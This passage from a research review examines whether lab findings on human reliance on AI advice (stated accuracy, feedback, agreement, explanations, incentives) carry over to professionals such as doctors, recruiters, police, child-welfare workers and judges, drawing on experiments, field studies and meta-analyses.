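Few researchers have checked whether pay matters. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers and found that 52 mentioned a bonus. Researchers usually chose the amount without explaining why. Thirty-six papers gave a purpose for the incentives, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, but only 12 discussed what effect the incentives may have had. Kaur and colleagues compared Yin's null result with another team's finding that rewards affected over-reliance. The studies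 that varied pay used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so the disagreement is hard to interpret.

Haduong and Smith tried to increase the pressure that small sums create by threatening people with losses, which tend to motivate more strongly than equal gains. Their participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, both before and after seeing an AI's answer. In the first experiment, 40 people received fixed pay and 45 could lose part of a bonus with each mistake. For the second group, a mistake cost 80 cents from a possible $2 in the high-stakes half of the task and 10 cents from a possible $1 in the other half.

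In the high-stakes half, people accepted the AI's corrections more often than people on fixed pay did (a higher RAIR, p = 0.008), and were about as likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's advice was wrong (RSR). In the low-stakes half, they were less likely than people on fixed pay to keep a correct answer against wrong advice (p = 0.013). Haduong and Smith conclude that people use AI advice more appropriately when more is at stake.

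Their results support this only weakly, because the effects were tiny. The effect size they report, the rank-biserial correlation, is the chance that a score from one group is higher than a score from the other, minus the chance that it is lower:

r = Pr(X > Y) − Pr(X < Y)

It ranges from −1 to 1, and was 0.023 for the rise in RAIR and −0.021 for the fall in RSR. Differences this small could not be significant with only 85 independent scores, so the tests presumably counted every decision separately. Decisions by the same person are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes p-values smaller than they should be. In a second experiment, with 76 people and an explanation beside each of the AI's answers, the high stakes no longer raised RAIR significantly.

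The pressure also didn't improve people's decisions. Final accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the threat of losses, about what guessing would achieve. Haduong and Smith picked reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which may be part of the reason. Switching to the AI's advice more often helps little when that advice is no better than chance.

According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, a more recent study by researchers at three French and Italian universities found that access to AI advice lowered people's accuracy from 27% to 9% because they trusted wrong answers. Financial incentives barely helped in that study too.

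Real stakes, which include blame and responsibility as well as money, may still affect how people use advice, but they don't necessarily make people more careful with it. Haduong and Smith cite a survey of managers in which pressure from responsibility made reliance on AI less appropriate. Buçinca and colleagues note that people take mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis. It would therefore be wrong to assume that professionals differ from crowd workers only in being more careful, but experiments with bonuses of a few dollars can't show how the two groups do differ.

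### One session and months of use

Participants in the first 2019 experiment made forty predictions in one sitting. Someone who uses a model at work may see thousands, and should come to know it far better. A model with a long-run accuracy of 80% will usually get between 13 and 19 cases right in a random set of twenty (65% to 95%), and between 775 and 825 right in a thousand. A user who kept count over a thousand cases would have little reason to consult the stated accuracy. In 2019, most of the effect of stating the accuracy disappeared after one feedback screen, and it would probably shrink further with months of good feedback.

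Yin's participants got an exact tally of the model's successes, but never learned whether any single prediction was right. People seldom get such good feedback at work. They are more likely to find out about individual cases, often late, and nobody adds them up. They may then react more to a memorable mistake than to a percentage. Yin and colleagues cite research by Kun Yu and others in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes, and experiments in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it was better than they were. They also ask how long people would take to notice that a model performs much worse in use than in testing, which an experiment with forty predictions and a summary screen can't measure.

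Where outcomes never become known, more time with a model may not help. The college staff in Lu and Yin's example could judge the admissions model for years by whether it agrees with them, and each agreement might make them more confident in the model. This is a guess, because Lu and Yin's experiments also took place in single sessions. Raees and Papangelis say that how reliance develops over time is under-explored.

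Users of a general-purpose AI also carry expectations from one task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a student who uses an AI to correct an essay's grammar and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city, even though the student has seen how accurate it is only on grammar. In Yin's speed-dating experiments, participants saw the model's performance on the only task it did.

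## Whether the findings hold for professionals making high-stakes decisions

Some researchers test professionals on invented or past cases. This addresses the complaint that crowd workers lack expertise, but a doctor's mistake about an invented patient has no real consequences. Other researchers study professionals at work, where decisions affect real families or defendants, but they have much less control over what the professionals see.

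The most direct test would use the same procedure with crowd workers and professionals, and *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) comes close. The researchers used four tasks suited to crowd workers to build a statistical model of how people respond to advice. They then gave clinicians biopsy data and advice from a trained AI, and the model largely held. This is encouraging for laboratory research in general, but each of Yin's findings still needs its own evidence.

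### Stated accuracy

Yin found that people follow a model more when its stated accuracy is high, and the closest match to this finding among professionals comes from recruitment. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates to judge 44 job applications each, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and their instructions gave its accuracy. Recruiters followed the 85% AI more often than the 75% AI, and followed the 100% AI most often.

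This agrees with Yin's result but doesn't isolate the effect of the stated figure. Yin's participants saw identical predictions whatever figure they had read, whereas the recruiters' AIs differed in quality. The recruiters also practiced on twelve applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, so they had seen how good it was before the 32 applications that counted.

Dell'Acqua calls this a field experiment because the recruiters were doing their usual kind of work on the platform where they normally found it. But the applications came from an international survey of adults' skills, and the recruiters had to judge mathematical ability alone. No real applicant stood to lose a job, so the study is better evidence about expertise than about stakes. Of the 181 recruiters, 19 failed a simple attention check, about the same proportion as Buçinca's group excluded on Mechanical Turk,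 which is a reason not to blame crowd workers alone for inattention.

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often than those with the 75% AI, but they spent less time on each application and judged less accurately on a scale that took their confidence into account. The difference was not clear on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the 75% group's advantage. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people stop making an effort when they think an AI is good enough. If so, a high accuracy figure could raise reliance and lower the quality of decisions.

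Doctors may follow a model before they know anything about its accuracy. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), Hussain, Lam and colleagues asked 32 doctors to choose between two treatments for twelve invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The doctors first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, then a simulated model's predictions for the individual patient. They learned how the model had performed in testing, and whether its training data had included similar patients, only after seeing its predictions.

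In one case where the model contradicted the trial, 28 of the 32 doctors switched to the treatment the model favoured before learning anything about its quality. In another, 23 switched, and only three changed again when they learned that the model's training data had included no similar patients, though their confidence fell. In a third, nine changed their choice after learning about the model's quality, so the effect of this information varied between cases.

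Hussain and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine uncritically, but that may be too harsh. The patients were invented, so neither treatment was the correct one, and a prediction for a particular patient can reasonably outweigh a trial that excluded similar people. The experiment also presented test results together with facts about the training data, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of a single accuracy figure.

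### Experience of the model's performance

Neither Dell'Acqua nor Hussain's group tested Yin's finding that stated accuracy matters less once people have seen a model perform. To test it, researchers would need to give professionals different accuracy figures for the same model, then show them all the same results.

Research on doctors suggests that a run of good advice can be dangerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had scripted them. The first ten were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

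| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, the rate of false negatives was 2.7% without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. Professional training therefore doesn't always prevent over-reliance. But none of Dratsch's radiologists began with a run of bad suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much the good start contributed to their over-reliance.

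People can keep a false impression even after seeing disappointing results. The trade publication DHInsights reported on experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, in which an AI classified patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but doctors who had seen the outcomes still judged it highly effective for the patients the AI had called highly sensitive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, also describes the opposite reaction, in which clinicians' trust collapsed after an error even though the AI was performing within expected bounds.

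The results may differ from Yin's because there was no exact tally, though that is a guess. These studies did not test Yin's finding, but they give reason to doubt that professionals at work learn a model's true accuracy as quickly as her participants did from one screen.

### Agreement with one's own judgement

Professionals also seem to prefer advice that confirms what they think. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, gave 124 Dutch police officers written scenarios in which a mock AI system, similar to one the Dutch police were developing, advised them on fencing off the area of a crime. Officers trusted the advice more and were more likely to follow it when it matched their professional intuition. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, also found that psychologists were more willing to trust and accept an AI's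 advice on triaging patients when it agreed with expert judgement.

Both experiments support the idea behind Lu and Yin's work but test a different claim. Lu and Yin showed that past agreement with a model makes people follow its later predictions. Selten's group, like Bashkirova and Krpan, measured how people react to a recommendation that itself agrees or disagrees with them. An officer may like a suggestion because it confirms a hunch without coming to trust the system that made it.

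*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment in which most participants were nurses, found a hint of such a carry-over. Participants who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next. But this was only a correlation, and it would appear without any carry-over if some participants trusted AI more in general.

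Selten and colleagues conclude that AI will not overturn professionals' intuitive judgements. But the doctors in Hussain's experiment readily abandoned their first choices. They had made those choices a few minutes earlier from a trial summary, and half of them were still residents in internal medicine. The police officers in Selten's experiment could draw on experience of their own work. If the doctors were less confident than the officers, the contrast fits Lu and Yin's view that people test a model against the answers they feel confident about, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell whether confidence explains it.

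### Explanations

The evidence on whether professionals benefit most from explanations is mixed, and much of it is unfavourable. They should benefit most if, as Wang and Yin suggest, knowledge of the subject makes explanations work.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors working in dermatology on 16 exam questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing a language model's answer with links to medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their RAIR (right advice accepted) was 64.3%, and their RSR (wrong advice resisted) was 64.6%.

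The doctors also judged whether each source really supported the AI's answer, and the two ratios varied greatly with that judgement:

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| RSR | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

When doctors thought a source backed the AI, they accepted far more of its correct answers, but they also abandoned their own correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where it was wrong. All the doctors saw sources, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding them. Chanda's group told the doctors to judge the sources separately from the answer, but a doctor who found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see the sources as supporting it.

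*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with non-tutors. The 95 participants judged whether tutors had praised students well, with advice from GPT-4 models. Written explanations, unlike highlighting of the relevant words, made people follow the advice more whether it was right or wrong, which increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. The experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, and so gained less from the AI than they could have.

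Other experiments with professionals have had mixed results. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians diagnosing breast cancer did better with AI, but two of the versions with added explanations lowered their accuracy by about seven percentage points compared with the simplest version. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for doctors who were not specialists in the task, which seems to contradict Wang and Yin. But the advice in that study was correct, so doctors would have improved even by accepting it without thinking.

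*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, also found that the effects of both explanations and expertise were inconsistent. Researchers have tested the general idea that explanations help experts, and have often found that they don't. Wang and Yin make the narrower claim that a given explanation helps more when people know the subject. Testing that would require an experiment in which experts and novices see the same explanations of both right and wrong advice.

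### Decisions about real people

Researchers can't ethically give child-protection workers false risk scores to see whether they notice, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced wrong scores by accident. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied 11,802 reports to the county's child-welfare hotline from before and after August 2016, when the county introduced a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for risk. Call workers decided which reports to investigate. The fault fed some wrong information into the tool, so the score they saw was sometimes too high or too low.

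Workers did use the scores. Of the reports that the tool rated most serious, they referred 71% for investigation, up from 58% before it was introduced. But they often departed from wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they referred almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. They referred 66% of all reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

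This result is more encouraging than that of the mammogram experiment, probably because the workers had other information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct details. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Yin's participants had only a short profile. An expert who can check a recommendation against independent evidence may catch errors that a crowd worker would miss, but may do no better when no other evidence reveals the AI's mistake.

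The study also shows how hard it is to infer reliance from behaviour at work. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report, so some may have followed the score to avoid seeking approval, or to avoid blame if a child came to harm. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it had no capacity for more. A worker might therefore believe a high score and still give priority to another family.

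Researchers can run randomized experiments in the field by varying whether a professional sees advice, without changing the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random, the judge received risk scores and a recommendation either to release the person without a deposit or to require cash bail. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of these cases, compared with 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't see it. The advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and it did not make the decisions more accurate.

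Measuring accuracy took some ingenuity, because if a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released without it. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases without scores and 100 with them, and that N people in each group would stay out of trouble if released. Random assignment makes N about the same in both groups, but nobody knows what it is. Without scores, the judge releases 75 people, of whom 60 stay out of trouble. With scores, the judge releases 70, of whom 58 do. The errors are the people released who get into trouble, plus the people who had to post bail unnecessarily:

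errors without scores = 15 + (N − 60) = N − 45

errors with scores = 12 + (N − 58) = N − 46

We don't know the total number of errors in either group, but N cancels when we subtract one total from the other, so the scores must have prevented one error per hundred cases. In the real trial the difference was close to zero. The method assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

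Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the wider research on courts and concludes that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. These results suggest that an effect on reliance found in the laboratory could be very small in a courtroom, where the judge has many other things to consider. They don't contradict Yin's findings, because the Dane County trial varied whether the judge saw advice, not what the judge knew about its accuracy.

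Two recent randomized trials with clinicians also don't test Yin's four findings, because they tested whether AI improves diagnosis. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without. *From Tool to Teammate* is somewhat relevant to Yin's procedure, in which people always answer before they see the advice. Clinicians scored 9.9 points higher than a comparison group when they saw a customized chatbot's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they gave their own first. The difference between the two orders was not significant.

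### Combined results from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. For decisions between fixed options, which is what Yin studied, the loss was 0.27. Tasks in which people created something showed a gain of 0.19, but it was not reliably above zero.

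The type of participant made no significant difference. That is mildly reassuring about the use of crowd workers, but the analysis measured performance, not reliance, and the experiments varied so much that it could easily have missed a real difference.

Whether people or the AI did better at the task mattered far more. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design and pool of participants for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People scored 81% at classifying birds, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

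This adds to the doubt about applying Yin's results to professionals who outperform the AI. But such professionals don't always benefit from AI advice. The algorithm's advice didn't help the Dane County judge, who made fewer errors than the algorithm would have made alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

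This time crowd workers gained significantly less from AI than other participants did, and explanations were associated with larger gains. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as exploratory, because experiments that differ in their participants usually differ in their tasks too. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Even if the gap is real, a difference in performance can't show whether crowd workers gain less because they reject good advice or because they accept bad advice.
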